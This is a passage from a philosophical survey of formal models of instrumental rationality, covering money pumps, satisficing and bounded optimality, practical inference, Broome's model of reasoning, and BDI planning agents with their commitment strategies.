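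One can dispute this step. Gustafsson describes a rule for choosing from a cycle that rules out an option if another option beats both it and everything it beats. A beats both A minus $25 and C, the only option that A minus $25 beats. The rule therefore excludes A minus $25 when the tenant makes a single choice among all four options, based only on her preferences, but it would not protect her if the agency made its offers one at a time.

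If basic desires are the standard, the axioms become harder to defend. The tenant's desires for space, a view and a short commute may fit several rankings of the apartments equally well, including the cyclic one and at least one without a cycle. She can then act consistently with her desires even when she refuses a trade that her current preferences favour. So she can keep her cyclic preferences and avoid the money pump by refusing one trade.

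Thoma therefore considers a different definition, on which preferring B to A means being disposed to choose B when only the two are available. On this definition, the tenant can no longer choose against her preferences. Suppose she first ranks C above B and B above A, so she accepts both exchanges. Before the last offer, her ranking changes to A, A minus $25, C, B, from best to worst, so she pays. Neither ranking contains a cycle, yet she has lost $25. A tenant with cyclic dispositions could avoid the loss if her dispositions changed at the right moment. Thoma concludes that an agent has an instrumental reason to avoid cycles only if it wants its dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across contexts. She reaches a parallel conclusion about separability, which plays the role of independence in Savage's theory.

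Sometimes a cycle of preferences seems reasonable. In a well-known puzzle, a person wears a device that causes pain and has, say, a thousand settings. Each step up earns him money and causes no extra pain that he can notice, so he always prefers the next step, yet he prefers the first setting to the last. Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental Rationality Revamped*, accepts that cyclic preferences can be rational but argues that instrumental rationality sometimes requires restraint, to avoid a self-defeating series of choices. As Thoma points out, many decision theorists would reject this requirement because they think the constraints of rationality apply only at a single time.

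The best reply to Thoma makes two points. First, Gustafsson's pump targets the structure of an agent's preferences and holds those preferences fixed, so a tenant whose ranking changes halfway through isn't a counterexample. Paying at the first offer is reasonable given what the agent expects to do later, and she expects to do it because her preferences are cyclic. Second, most agents have reason to want stable preferences. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, observes that people who moved house every month would always be paying the costs of moving and never enjoying the better housing. Anyone who makes expensive changes needs to stay content with the results for a while.

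These points narrow the dispute, but Thoma's condition still applies. An agent that has no long-term projects and does not want to choose tomorrow as it does today could violate the axioms without defeating any of its ends.

### Can any behaviour count as maximising?

Piper objects that the model becomes empty if every action counts as maximising utility. Her example is Sylvester, who must rank his ends of being a dentist, being a poet and making a lot of money. He decides that life as a rich dentist would make him happier overall than life as a poet. He then finds himself writing poems, attending readings, publishing a little magazine and neglecting his patients, and this deeply troubles him. A defender of the model could reply that Sylvester now ranks poetry first, but if the same reply can be given for any action, no action could conflict with the agent's ranking. Denying that Sylvester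 is really acting does not help either, since publishing a magazine is clearly an action.

The model is not empty, because the axioms restrict combinations of choices, even though almost any single choice is compatible with them. Once the fox's choices have given berries a utility of 6, the model predicts that it will prefer a 70 per cent chance of grapes to berries for certain. If it takes the berries, the prediction is false. Allais's subjects made two choices that no utility function fits. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) criticises models that infer preferences from behaviour for failing when someone favours rock music at one time and electronic music at another.

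But this reply works only if the modeller limits how often preferences may change and how finely the agent may distinguish outcomes. The tenant could claim, for example, that she likes A less when she has paid for it and could have had it for free. If any such circumstance can count as making the outcome different, no series of choices can violate the axioms.

Sylvester remains a hard case for the version of the model that defines preferences as dispositions to choose, because on that definition he seems to prefer poetry. If preferences are instead attitudes that he can act against, we can say that he prefers dentistry but fails to pursue it, and his regret is evidence for this. Thoma thinks the dispositional definition offers the best chance of justifying the axioms, but Piper's objection damages that definition most.

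### Agents that cannot compute the maximum

Schmidtz begins with a man who must decide whether to fight for a cause he believes in or stay with a family that needs him. His friends advise him to list the possible outcomes, estimate their probabilities and utilities, and multiply. He can only guess at all three, and he sees no reason to trust the formula when he has "nothing but question marks to plug into it".

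This is an objection to using the formula as a procedure, not to the theorem, which does not require anyone to calculate. It also casts some doubt on the assumption that real agents have consistent preferences over so many gambles, because they would need a way to keep those preferences consistent without calculating.

Schmidtz defends an alternative called satisficing, which means searching until one finds something good enough and then stopping. A satisficer in a cafeteria takes the first meal that is adequately nutritious and tasty. An optimiser looks at everything, or stops when further search is no longer worthwhile. The two may choose the same meal, but they need different information. The satisficer needs a standard for an acceptable meal, while the optimiser who stops early needs to know the chance of finding a better one and how much better it would be. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg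 listed the features he wanted in a house and resolved to buy the first that had 85 per cent of them. He bought the first house he looked at, which had 85 per cent.

Schmidtz uses the example of choosing toothpaste to argue against the view that a sensible satisficer is really an optimiser who accounts for the time and effort of searching. An optimiser would have to search for the best moment to stop comparing brands, and the information needed to find it may not be worth gathering. If she settles for a rough idea of when to stop, she is satisficing.

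Schmidtz thinks it rational to satisfice in one part of life because this leaves time for the others, so that life as a whole goes better. This defence gives no reason to prefer a worse option when a better one is already available. If a seller who wants more money receives satisfactory offers of $200,000 and $210,000 at the same moment, he has no reason to take the lower one. The philosopher Michael Slote holds that taking it can be rational, but Schmidtz replies that whatever makes the higher offer better is a reason to choose it.

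Even then, a best option may not exist. Schmidtz borrows the example of an immortal with a bottle of wine that improves every day. Whatever day he chooses to drink it, the next would have been better, so he should just pick a day. Schmidtz thinks that conflicts between a person's deepest values can also lack a best resolution.

Russell and Subramanian respond to the limits of computation by changing what an agent's design should optimise. A perfectly rational agent selects the best action at every moment. Let V(f, E) be the expected value of following rule f in a range of environments E. Perfect rationality then requires the f with the highest V, whether or not any machine could carry it out. No machine can carry it out in tournament chess. A program that searches to the end of the game would find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on the clock.

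A bounded-optimal agent instead runs the best program that its machine can run. If L_M is the set of programs that run on machine M, and V(l, M, E) is the expected value of running program l on it, the best program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), for l in L_M

An example from Russell and Subramanian shows how the best program depends on the environment. Three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. When time runs out, the agent uses the best answer it has. If it knows that it has 8 seconds, it should run only the slowest procedure, for a value of 0.7. Suppose instead that the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds. The slowest procedure then has a 30 per cent chance of finishing before the deadline, so running it alone is worth 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.21. Running the quickest and then the middle one yields 0.2 if the deadline falls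 between 2 and 7 seconds and 0.5 if it falls later, for an expected value of 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.25.

Satisficing can be part of such a design. Russell and Subramanian describe a program that runs procedures suited to longer and longer deadlines and stops when an answer reaches a preset level of quality. If that level is suitable and the machine is faster by a constant factor, the program does as well as programs built for a particular time limit. An agent then has a reason to settle for a given standard, because the standard is part of a good program. Agents can also reduce deliberation by adopting plans and keeping to them.

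On this account, an agent can be as rational as its machine allows without ever calculating an expected utility. But someone still has to find the best program, and Russell and Subramanian prove their results only for very simple agents. They expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve when there are many more programs to choose from. The definition is therefore clearer as a standard for judging designs than as advice to an agent whose design is already fixed.

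### Rational choice as a learned procedure

Leibo and colleagues make the more radical proposal that maximising is a custom. They suggest that people mostly act by completing patterns absorbed from their culture, much as a large language model continues a text. In effect, a person asks what someone like them does in a situation like this. On this view, listing options, evaluating their consequences and choosing the option with the highest expected value is one procedure among many, which communities such as economists and engineers teach and punish departures from. A journal may reject an economist's paper for violating the axioms, and a manager who decides without a cost-benefit analysis may suffer professionally.

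Leibo and colleagues support this with a study of bow makers among the Hadza, who hunt with bows. Expert makers systematically lacked knowledge of some trade-offs in bow design, and most justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way", yet their bows work well. An observer could model these makers as solving an optimisation problem, but Leibo and colleagues think they are more likely applying inherited knowledge.

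They also object that rational-choice theories depend on preferences that the modeller supplies. In their own account, preferences develop within the model from a person's memories, identity and social surroundings. They claim that their theory is simpler because it explains the same behaviour with one mechanism, whereas rational-choice theories need both a maximiser and a utility function for every context.

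The claim about simplicity is doubtful. A network that has absorbed a whole culture contains far more detail than a utility function, and if it can complete any pattern, it faces Piper's objection too. The case against maximising as a universal mental mechanism is stronger, and the bow makers are a good example. But that case doesn't affect the representation theorem, because inherited customs could produce consistent preferences as well as calculation could. The cultural origin of a procedure also doesn't settle whether people have good reason to follow it, since a tenant who learned to avoid cyclic preferences from her economics teacher still keeps her $25.

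## The agent that infers means from ends

People often reason from an end to an act without comparing any numbers. For example, someone who wants to make a hut habitable, and believes it won't be habitable unless he heats it, concludes that he must heat it. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright discussed this example in 1963 and called the reasoning practical inference. Models in this tradition treat choosing a means as drawing a conclusion from an end and a belief about what would bring it about, and they specify which conclusions the agent may draw.

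### Necessary and sufficient means

Von Wright later set out the inference roughly as follows:

- A intends to bring about p.
- A believes that he cannot bring about p unless he does a.
- Therefore, A sets himself to do a.

The conclusion is that A starts to act, not just that he should. Von Wright allowed for exceptions, such as A forgetting the time or somebody preventing him.

Because the second premise names a necessary means, acquiring further ends does not weaken the link between means and end. If the hut's owner also wants to save fuel, his ends conflict, but a habitable hut still requires heat. Heat may not be enough, though, since the roof may leak. Many ends have no single necessary means. *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* (van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci, 2022) describes someone who wants to open a parcel and could rip the cardboard, cut the tape with a knife or use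 scissors. None of these is necessary, so von Wright's inference doesn't select any of them.

In a 1966 article, the philosopher Anthony Kenny proposed a logic that covers such cases. Just as deductive rules never lead from truth to falsehood, he wanted rules for practical reasoning that never lead from a plan that is satisfactory for the agent's purposes to one that is not. A plan is satisfactory for a goal if carrying it out would guarantee the goal. Practical inference therefore runs in the opposite direction to deduction. Given the facts F, one may infer a plan P from a goal G exactly when F and P together entail G.

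The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example that suits this logic, in which someone has to bake a loaf of bread and a cake for a display on Marie Antoinette. Suppose that she thinks only about the bread:

- Goal: there is a loaf.
- Fact: if I bake all the flour into one giant loaf, there is a loaf.
- Plan: I bake all the flour into one giant loaf.

This would be a fallacy as a deduction, because there could be a loaf without a giant one, but it is valid as a practical inference because the plan and the fact together entail the goal. If the baker also wants a cake, and the giant loaf would leave no flour for one, she may no longer infer the plan, even though it still guarantees a loaf. If there is enough flour, a plan to divide it between a small loaf and a cake is satisfactory for both goals. Unlike an extra premise in a deduction, an extra goal can invalidate a practical conclusion,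 so the baker's conclusion is safe only if she has listed every goal that the plan might affect.

Kenny's test is also very permissive. "Bake a loaf and burn down the kitchen" is satisfactory for the goal of having a loaf, and only a further goal of keeping the kitchen excludes it. An impossible plan is satisfactory for any goal, because a contradiction entails everything, so the agent must check separately that it can carry out the plan. The test also ignores costs, so flying is a sufficient means of getting to a job in Alaska even if the ticket costs more than the job pays and a merchant ship offers free passage. But the test is too strict for ordinary life in that it rejects plans that might fail. The fox's ladder works with a probability of 0.7, so fetching it is not a satisfactory plan for getting grapes.

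Von Wright's inference about the hut fails Kenny's test, because heat alone does not guarantee a habitable hut. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that accepting both kinds of inference in response causes a problem if a reason for an end is always some reason for each necessary means and each sufficient means. Suppose a woman has reason to see Alaska. For her to see Alaska, it must be true that she sees Alaska or robs a bank, so she has some reason to make that true. Robbing a bank is sufficient to make it true, so she has some reason to rob a bank. By the same argument, she has some reason to do anything at all.

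### Judging means by experience

Kenny's logic takes the facts about what leads to what as given. Van Berkel and colleagues ask how an agent arrives at such beliefs and how it can compare several means to one end. Their logic, which develops some of von Wright's ideas, represents time as a tree in which each moment has a single past but may have several possible next moments. Let □ mean "in every possible next moment", ◇ "in some possible next moment" and ⟨A⟩ "in the moment that actually comes next". If d means that the agent has just performed a certain action, and φ is a result, there are three operators:

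- The agent would bring about φ by the action: □(d → φ).
- The agent could do so: □(d → φ) ∧ ◇d.
- The agent will do so: □(d → φ) ∧ ⟨A⟩d.

The first operator is weaker than it sounds. Under it, a fox that cannot fly "would" reach the grapes by flying, because there is no possible next moment in which it has flown and missed them. The second operator excludes this case by requiring that the action be possible.

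The constant e represents expectations and is true at the moments that fit what the agent expected. The formula □((d ∧ e) → φ) means that the action leads to φ in every next moment that the agent expects. An action is an instrument for φ, for a particular agent at a particular time, if it brought about φ at least once when the agent performed it within some stretch of the past, and the agent now expects that it would do so again. An excellent instrument would have brought about φ throughout that stretch. Even an excellent instrument can fail the next time, because the next moment may be one that the agent did not expect.

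Van Berkel and colleagues compare instruments by dividing each one's past successes by its number of trials. In their worked example, one action has succeeded in both of its trials and another in two of three, so the first is better, with a ratio of 1 against 2/3. But an action that worked on its only trial would also rank above one that worked 999 times in 1,000, so they allow a minimum number of trials to be set. With a minimum of three, the first action no longer qualifies and the second becomes the best. If a good instrument must succeed at least 75 per cent of the time, the second action is still not a good one.

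Their way of counting is open to question because it includes a failure only if the agent had expected the action to work. Suppose a woman tries a stiff key nine times without success, each time thinking it might not turn, and then a tenth time when it is bound to turn. If she now expects it to turn, the key has a perfect record, because the nine failures don't count. This fits poorly with their remark that an agent should ignore its past expectations when it selects the relevant experience.

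The ratio also ignores every effect except φ. A knife may open every parcel but damage half of the contents. Van Berkel and colleagues recognise this problem with the example of an atomic bomb, which might be an excellent instrument for ending a war but still a bad one because of its other effects. They leave bad instruments undefined, whereas a model with utilities would include the other effects in the outcomes. Their logic also does not cover sequences of actions or means that nobody has tried, although much of what people call planning consists of putting untried steps in order.

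### What reasoning can achieve

*A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2018) formalises John Broome's view that rationality is coherence among the attitudes a person has at one time, while reasoning is a conscious, rule-governed process in which some attitudes give rise to another. Broome asks whether reasoning can make a person rational. Economists seldom ask this, although they often blame odd choices on errors of reasoning.

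In the model, a mind M is a set of attitudes, each of which combines a content with a type, such as (I swim, intention). A rule consists of a set of premises P and a conclusion c, and it works as follows:

M becomes M ∪ {c} if M contains all of P; otherwise M stays the same.

If someone intends to swim and believes that swimming requires undressing, a rule can add the intention to undress. The person applies rules until no rule adds anything new. A set of rules achieves a requirement of rationality if the resulting mind satisfies it, whatever mind the person started with. Most of the requirements that Dietrich and colleagues consider are of three kinds.

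| Kind of requirement | What it demands | Example | Can reasoning achieve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closedness | Anyone with certain attitudes must have a further one | Intending the necessary means to an intended end | Yes |
| Consistency | Nobody may have certain attitudes together | Not believing both p and not-p | No |
| Completeness | Everyone must have at least one of certain attitudes | Preferring one of two options or being indifferent | Only with rules that can make a consistent mind inconsistent |

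Closedness requirements have the same if-then form as the rules. For any theory of rationality, one can write a rule for each of its closedness requirements, and together these rules never make a consistent mind inconsistent. Rules cannot restore consistency, because they only add attitudes, so anyone who starts with contradictory beliefs will still have them after reasoning. An arbitrary rule such as "always prefer x to y" can easily meet a completeness requirement, but it would give cyclic preferences to a person who already prefers y to z and z to x.

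Thoma's tenant, who prefers apartment B to A, C to B, and A to C, illustrates the difference. Transitivity is a closedness requirement, so she can reason from her first two preferences to a preference for C over A. But she still prefers A to C, and no rule can remove either of these opposite preferences.

Choosing among several sufficient means leads to a similar difficulty. Dietrich and colleagues discuss Buridan's ass, which starves midway between two identical bales of hay because it cannot choose one. Rationality requires it to intend to go to one bale or the other. Broome proposes that the ass may have a rule for going left and a rule for going right, and is free to choose which to follow. Dietrich and colleagues object that nothing in the reasoning prevents it from following both and ending up with conflicting intentions, which further reasoning cannot undo. A rule that applied only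 when the ass had no intention yet would solve the problem, but Broome denies that people can reason from the absence of an attitude. Someone who could open a parcel with either a knife or scissors faces the same problem. The model therefore handles von Wright's necessary means well, but needs something besides reasoning to settle on one of several sufficient means.

Broome answers that automatic processes normally keep people from having contradictory beliefs. Dietrich and colleagues add that reasoning can help indirectly. It might remove the grounds for an attitude, which then fades, or produce a conscious belief that displaces an unconscious one. They also suggest that a person who makes different choices in equivalent situations may have made no error of reasoning. She may have no preference between the options, so reasoning gives her no intention and automatic processes determine her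 choice.

These negative results depend on Broome's claim that the conclusion of reasoning cannot be the absence of an attitude. That claim is hard to accept without qualification. A detective who believes that the butler was in London, and then finds proof that he was in Paris, seems to reason her way out of the first belief. On Broome's view, her reasoning gives her only the new belief, and she loses the old one by some other process. The distinction may be sound, but because she loses the old belief either way, the limits of reasoning are less dramatic than the theorem suggests.

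### Adopting the means or dropping the end

The model also bears on the dispute about the scope of means-end coherence. On the wide-scope view, the ruler who thinks he must kill his rival to stay in power can satisfy the requirement by giving up his ambition. On the narrow-scope view, anyone who intends an end and believes a means is necessary for it is rationally required to intend the means. Dietrich and colleagues build the wide-scope view into their model without defending it, so an agent can satisfy the requirement either by lacking the end or by intending the means. But if the ruler follows their rules and reasons from what he intends and believes, he comes to intend the murder, and no rule leads him to give up his ambition instead.

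Niko Kolodny raised a related objection to the wide-scope view in 2005. He argued that a person must be able to follow a requirement by reasoning, and that reasoning often runs in only one direction. A smoker who believes that she ought to quit but does not intend to can reason from that belief to an intention to quit. If she instead concluded from her lack of intention that she need not quit, she would be making an excuse.

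Ends and means are a better case for the wide-scope view, because people often abandon an end when they learn what it requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reformer who could improve a college's policy only by killing an old don who vetoes every change. The sensible response is to leave the policy alone. Defenders of the narrow-scope view can accept this because their requirement stops applying once the reformer gives up his end. Until then, they face the same difficulty as with the ruler, which they can soften by adding that what rationality requires is not always what he ought to do.

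On the wide-scope view, the reformer would also become coherent if he stopped believing that the killing was necessary merely because he disliked the thought of it. That would be wishful thinking, but a requirement of coherence does not rule it out. His fault would be ignoring the evidence, so the wide-scope view needs separate standards for belief. With those standards, it seems the better account of what is wrong with an incoherent mind.

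A person can sometimes keep an end in a weaker form. Suppose a woman believes she will arrive on time only if she steals her neighbour's car. She refuses to steal it, but she sees a very small chance of making it by bicycle. Some philosophers think she may still rationally intend to arrive on time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests instead that she may have punctuality as an aim without intending it.

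### Sylvan's challenge

In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan rejects the assumption, usually shared by both sides of the scope dispute, that rationality includes some requirement about means and ends. Sylvan accepts that a rational person's intentions have a detailed structure, but denies that means-end relations explain why the intentions are rational or that deliberation needs such relations to hold it together.

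The argument uses "means" in a narrow sense. Sylvan defines instrumental reasoning as starting from an intention to bring about some state of affairs, such as peace, and a belief that something, such as disarmament, would help. It ends in an intention to do that thing because it would help. Much of what philosophers call instrumental reasoning does not fit this definition. When someone builds a toy house for fun, laying a block is part of building the house and buying the blocks is a precondition, but Sylvan argues that neither is a means of producing the house.

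People sometimes treat their own actions purely as means, as when they work in a factory only for the wages. Sylvan regards this as alienation, because the action has no share in the value of anything the worker cares about, and thinks rationality should not demand it. Sylvan's account also covers tools, which one might argue are the real means, rather than actions. On this account, putting bread in a toaster is rational for the same reason as esteeming someone estimable, since in both cases one treats a thing in the way that fits it. Acting "in order to" get something is likewise a special case of acting "for the sake of" something, since people also act for the sake of a friend or of equality, which they need not be trying to produce.

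Sylvan also appeals to the value of rationality. A good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine. Similarly, if choosing suitable means is valuable only because it leads to the end, it adds no value once the end is achieved and has none if the end is never achieved. Sylvan holds that rationality always makes an attitude better in some respect, so rationality must consist in something other than choosing suitable means. Sylvan proposes instead that a person's ultimate values support her broader intentions, which in turn support intentions to carry out their parts and preconditions. Someone who values liberty and equality might intend to treat others as democratic equals, and then intend whatever that involves on a particular day.

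Part of the disagreement is about the word "means". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts anything that may help to bring about an end as a means, including playing one measure of a sonata and registering for a conference. In that sense, laying blocks and buying them are both means. Sylvan would reply that this usage hides a difference between eating each bite of a sandwich in order to finish it and eating each bite as part of enjoying the sandwich. The difference is real, but the usual requirement applies in both cases. If a builder intends to finish the house and knows that she must intend to lay more blocks, but does not intend to lay any, she is incoherent whether laying them is a means to finishing the house or part of finishing it.

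Some sensible actions also seem instrumental in the narrow sense. Howard, in Korsgaard's example, needs injections to live past fifty. He dreads them, and they aren't part of what he wants from a long life. If he took them only to stay alive, he would still seem fully rational. Sylvan could describe the injections as part of a larger activity of looking after Howard's health. But if any unpleasant means can count as part of a larger activity, the new account differs little from the old one.

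The argument from value persuades only those who already think that rationality always makes an attitude better. A madman who wants nuclear war and intends to press the button has coherent attitudes. Someone who sees nothing good in that coherence can reject the premise and still call him instrumentally rational. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace holds that a theory of rationality should explain the cleverness of people who skilfully do things they do not value. Sylvan denies that such cleverness is practical rationality, but a bored worker who finds the easiest way to meet a quota has plainly taken suitable means to an end.

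The formal models can't settle the dispute because they don't represent the distinction it depends on. In the Broomean model, the builder's reasoning adds an intention to lay a block, but the model doesn't specify whether she intends this as a means to the house or as part of building it.

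## The planning agent: intentions that persist

In the Broomean model, an intention is something that reasoning produces. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in a 1987 book that people also reason from the intentions they already have. Roy (2008), in *Thinking before Acting*, gives the example of a student who has decided to take a doctorate abroad. She treats that as settled when she plans her summer, and she may consider a holiday at home that would not otherwise have occurred to her. Bratman sees an intention as a commitment that normally lasts until the agent acts on it, not just a combination of beliefs and desires. Philosophers and computer scientists have since disagreed about how long such a commitment should last and whether a theory of rationality needs it.

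### Why agents with limited time make plans

Bratman started from the fact that people cannot reconsider everything all the time. Millgram's review of Bratman's book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* describes Timna, who plans to study for the next couple of hours and so doesn't have to think about films, the gym or a shift at her old restaurant. Her plan also lets other people, and Timna herself later on, rely on what she will do.

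Such plans are usually partial. Someone may decide this month to go to Paris, next week to take the train, and only the day before the trip to catch the 9.15. Once she has decided on Paris, means-end coherence requires her to settle on the necessary means in time. She can also rule out options that would keep her from going, without weighing them against the trip. She normally keeps to her decision until she has reason to reconsider it, whereas her desires may come and go without deliberation.

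Bratman's example of two equally good routes shows that an intention can change how an agent reasons without changing how she ranks her options. A driver likes Route 101 and Route 280 to San Francisco equally. After she picks 280, the routes are still equally good, but she looks for the turn that leads to 280 and declines an invitation to lunch at a place beside 101. Her intention is not simply a further reason for taking 280. If it were, people could give themselves reasons to do foolish things just by deciding to do them. Bratman called this bootstrapping and rejected it.

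Limited time justifies a general habit of not reconsidering. But if the driver can see that thinking again on this occasion would improve her choice, keeping to the plan looks like what Millgram calls plan-worship, by analogy with utilitarians who keep a rule even when breaking it would plainly do good. Bratman came to think that his first argument did not answer this objection, so he added another. He argued that planning is part of how people govern their own lives, and that because they care about doing so, they have a reason at each moment to act as their plans require.

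Millgram doubts that most people care much about governing themselves, since so many yearn to be swept away by passion or take jobs that put them at an employer's mercy. He also compares a self-governing person with a battalion commander acting on orders. If both plan incoherently, the same thing has gone wrong for both, though only one is trying to run his own life. The comparison is the stronger objection because it suggests that the fault lies in the incoherence itself.

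Temptation raises the similar problem of why someone should keep a resolution once her preferences have changed. *Agency and time* (Ferrero 2022) summarises two answers. Richard Holton holds that the point of a resolution is to prevent the re-evaluation that temptation would prompt. Bratman allows her to reconsider, provided she recognises that her new preference is temporary. Andreou asks why either answer should convince an agent whose rationality consists in serving her current values.

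Other philosophers explain the demands on intentions as demands on beliefs. Gilbert Harman observed that someone who intends to do something normally believes he will do it, which is why "I plan to win the lottery" sounds like a joke. If he also believes that doing it requires a step he won't take, his beliefs are inconsistent. Bratman replies that people can be mistaken about what they intend. Someone can therefore have consistent beliefs but inconsistent plans, and we still consider him irrational.

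### Persistent goals and side effects

In 1990 the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque published a logic that specifies exactly when an agent may abandon a goal. It describes attitudes using possible worlds. Wooldridge and Jennings explain these in *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages* with the example of a card player who lists every possible deal and rules out those that conflict with what she knows. Each remaining deal is a world, and she believes whatever is true in all of them. This is an idealisation, because it implies that she believes everything that follows from her beliefs.

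Cohen and Levesque's agent selects some of the worlds that it believes possible, and its goals are whatever is true in all the selected worlds. It has p as a persistent goal if it meets three conditions:

- It believes that p is now false.
- It has the goal that p be true later.
- It will keep that goal at least until it believes that p is true or that p will never be true.

An intention to act is a persistent goal of having done the act while believing that one was about to do it, so doing it by accident does not fulfil the intention. Under this definition, a fox that wanted a ladder only to reach some grapes would have to keep pursuing the ladder after the grapes had fallen to the ground. Cohen and Levesque therefore added a version that the agent may also drop when it stops believing in its reason for the goal.

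The definition helps separate what an agent intends from what it merely foresees. Suppose a patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that this will hurt. She can select only worlds she believes possible, and the filling hurts in all of them, so pain is one of her goals in the logic's thin sense. But it need not be a persistent goal. If she hears of an effective anaesthetic, she can drop the goal of pain and still intend to have the tooth filled. If the filling turns out to be painless, she will not try to bring about pain in some other way.

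This solution works only if she might stop believing that fillings hurt. If she remained certain of it, she would keep pain as a goal for as long as she had the goal of getting a filling, and the pain would meet all three conditions (assuming she is not already in pain). Yet her certainty does not seem enough to make her intend the pain.

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff dealt with this in 1991 by giving the agent separate sets of worlds for its beliefs, desires and intentions. Each world is a tree whose branches are possible courses of events, and the agent believes, wants or intends whatever holds in all the trees of the relevant set. The fox's belief trees might have branches for jumping, fetching the ladder and walking away, while its intention trees have only the branch for fetching the ladder. Each belief tree must contain some desire tree, and each desire tree some intention tree, so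 the agent cannot intend to follow a course that it believes is unavailable.

However, some desire and intention trees may match no belief tree. One of the patient's intention trees can therefore show a painless filling, even if she is certain that no filling is painless. Since pain does not occur in all her intention trees, she does not intend it. The drawback is that she could also intend the filling and believe that it always involves a visit to a dentist, without intending the visit. Because the logic blocks every inference from intending something to intending what the agent believes it involves, it has to include means-end coherence as a separate requirement.

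Rao and Georgeff distinguished three strategies for keeping an intention.

| Strategy | The agent keeps the intention until |
|---|---|
| Blind commitment | it believes that it has achieved the end |
| Single-minded commitment | it believes this, or no longer believes that the end is possible |
| Open-minded commitment | it believes this, or no longer has the end among its desires |

If someone cuts down the vine, a blindly committed fox keeps trying to get the grapes and a single-minded one stops. An open-minded fox stops too, because in the model, an agent cannot want what it no longer believes possible. The open-minded fox would also stop if it no longer liked grapes.

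### Bold and cautious agents

These strategies do not specify how often an agent should check whether its plan still makes sense. Ferrero describes how researchers can use IRMA, a computer architecture inspired by Bratman's theory, to compare stubborn, opportunistic and even capricious planners by experiment.

David Kinny and Georgeff published an early experiment on this question in 1991. Their simulated agent moved around a grid and scored points by reaching holes before they disappeared. A cautious agent reconsidered its plan after every step, while a bold one finished its plan before reconsidering. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and they measured each agent's score as a share of the points available. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones lost time to replanning. Cautious agents did better when it changed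 quickly, because they detected sooner that a hole had disappeared.

An invented example shows why the advantage switches. Suppose every hole is ten steps away, and planning and taking a step each take one unit of time. The bold agent plans once and reaches a hole in 11 units, while the cautious agent plans before every step and needs 20. If a fraction f of the holes vanish just after the agent's first step, the bold agent wastes 11 units on each of these and the cautious agent only 2. The average time per hole reached is then 11/(1 − f) for the bold agent and 20 + 2f/(1 − f) for the cautious one.

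| Holes that vanish | Bold agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 12.2 | 20.2 |
| 50 per cent | 22 | 22 |
| 90 per cent | 110 | 38 |

If planning took no time, the cautious agent would never be slower, so in this example persistence pays only because thinking is costly.

Kinny and Georgeff also tested agents that kept to a plan until a relevant event occurred, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for. These did better than agents that ignored such events. The experiment used one simple task in a small artificial world, so it is weak evidence about people. It supports Bratman's claim that an agent with limited time can gain by not reconsidering, but it doesn't support persisting when the agent can detect with little computation that its plan has failed. How bold an agent should be depends on its environment and is part of the wider problem of bounded optimality.

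### Intentions that break ties

Roy sets aside limits on time and memory and asks what intentions contribute to the decisions of an ideal agent. In one of his examples, an agent can take 40 for certain or flip a coin. Heads gives the agent nothing, and tails lets it choose between nothing and 100. The best plan is to flip the coin and take the 100 if possible, which has an expected value of 0.5 · 100 = 50. The agent does not need an intention to make this choice. But if the certain payment were also 50, the two plans would tie, and an agent that had already formed the intention to flip the coin could simply follow through on it.

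Roy represents an intention to reach an outcome as the set of outcomes that would achieve it. An agent's intentions are internally consistent only if none is the empty set, because no outcome could achieve such an intention. They are agglomerative if an agent that intends A and B separately also intends the outcomes common to both. Someone who intends to hear a concert and to be in Paris must then intend to hear a concert in Paris. If an agent with finitely many outcomes meets both conditions, it has a most precise intention, which consists of the outcomes that would achieve all its intentions at once.

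Roy also assumes for convenience that the agent intends whatever its intentions imply, so someone who intends to go to a Bob Dylan concert intends to go to a concert. This brings back the problem of side effects. If every outcome in which the dentist fills the tooth is painful, a patient who intends to have the tooth filled also intends to be in pain. Roy admits that the assumption is strong, but very few of his results depend on it.

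Intentions matter more when several agents have to coordinate. Suppose two friends want to meet but can't communicate, and each must go to one of two cafés. They both prefer the one with better coffee. Game theorists call this a Hi-Lo game, and the table gives the utility for each friend.

| | Second friend goes to the better café | Second friend goes to the worse café |
|---|---|---|
| First friend goes to the better café | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
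| First friend goes to the worse café | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Meeting at either café is an equilibrium, meaning that neither friend could gain by changing only his own choice. If a friend thinks the other will choose the better café with probability p, going there is worth 2p to him and going to the worse café is worth 1 − p. He should therefore choose the better café if p is above one third. The payoffs do not determine p, because what each friend should expect depends on what the other expects.

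Now suppose that each friend intends to meet at the better café, knows that the other intends this too, and expects the other to act on it. Then p is 1, so going to the better café is worth 2 and going to the worse one is worth nothing. An intention to meet at the worse café could coordinate them just as well, so Roy considers only intentions that are compatible with the payoffs. If a player counts one result as achieving its intention, it must also count any result it likes better. An intention to meet only at the worse café fails this test, and the only intention for a single result that passes is to meet at the better café.

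Roy also models how intentions filter options. The agent deletes choices that conflict with its intentions and groups together those whose differences are irrelevant to its intentions. In a game, this also affects other players. If one friend has ruled out the worse café and the other knows it, the other has no reason to go there. An agent might even form an intention in order to influence others. Roy's account explains well how friends can coordinate when they have suitable intentions and know that they do, but strangers who have formed no intentions about where to meet still face the original problem.

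### Pursuing an end over time

Planning theory adds requirements on intentions to the usual requirements on means and preferences. Tenenbaum (2023), in *Precis of rational powers in action*, argues that these additions are unnecessary if a theory starts from the pursuit of ends through extended action. Tenenbaum's theory, mentioned earlier, has intentional actions as both its inputs and its outputs. It requires agents to take sufficient means to the ends they are pursuing, and to give up or revise ends they realise are incompatible.

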